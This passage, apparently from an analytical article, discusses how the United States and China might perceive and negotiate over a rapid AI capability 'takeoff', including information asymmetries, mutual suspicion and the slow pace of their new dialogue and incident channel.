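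If a takeoff began in the United States, American officials would probably see it first, through companies' reports and outside evaluators such as METR. Beijing would see better public models and perhaps learn more from spies, but it could easily suspect that the best systems were still secret. An American offer of restraint might then look like an attempt to keep China in second place. If the takeoff began in China, Americans would have the same suspicion with even less information, because no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of a Chinese laboratory.

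There would also be little time to negotiate. The two governments agreed on a dialogue in May and held its first round four months later, in September. A laboratory working at three times normal speed would do a year of research in that time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where they could settle the simpler details of the incident channel, such as who answers it and which events to report.
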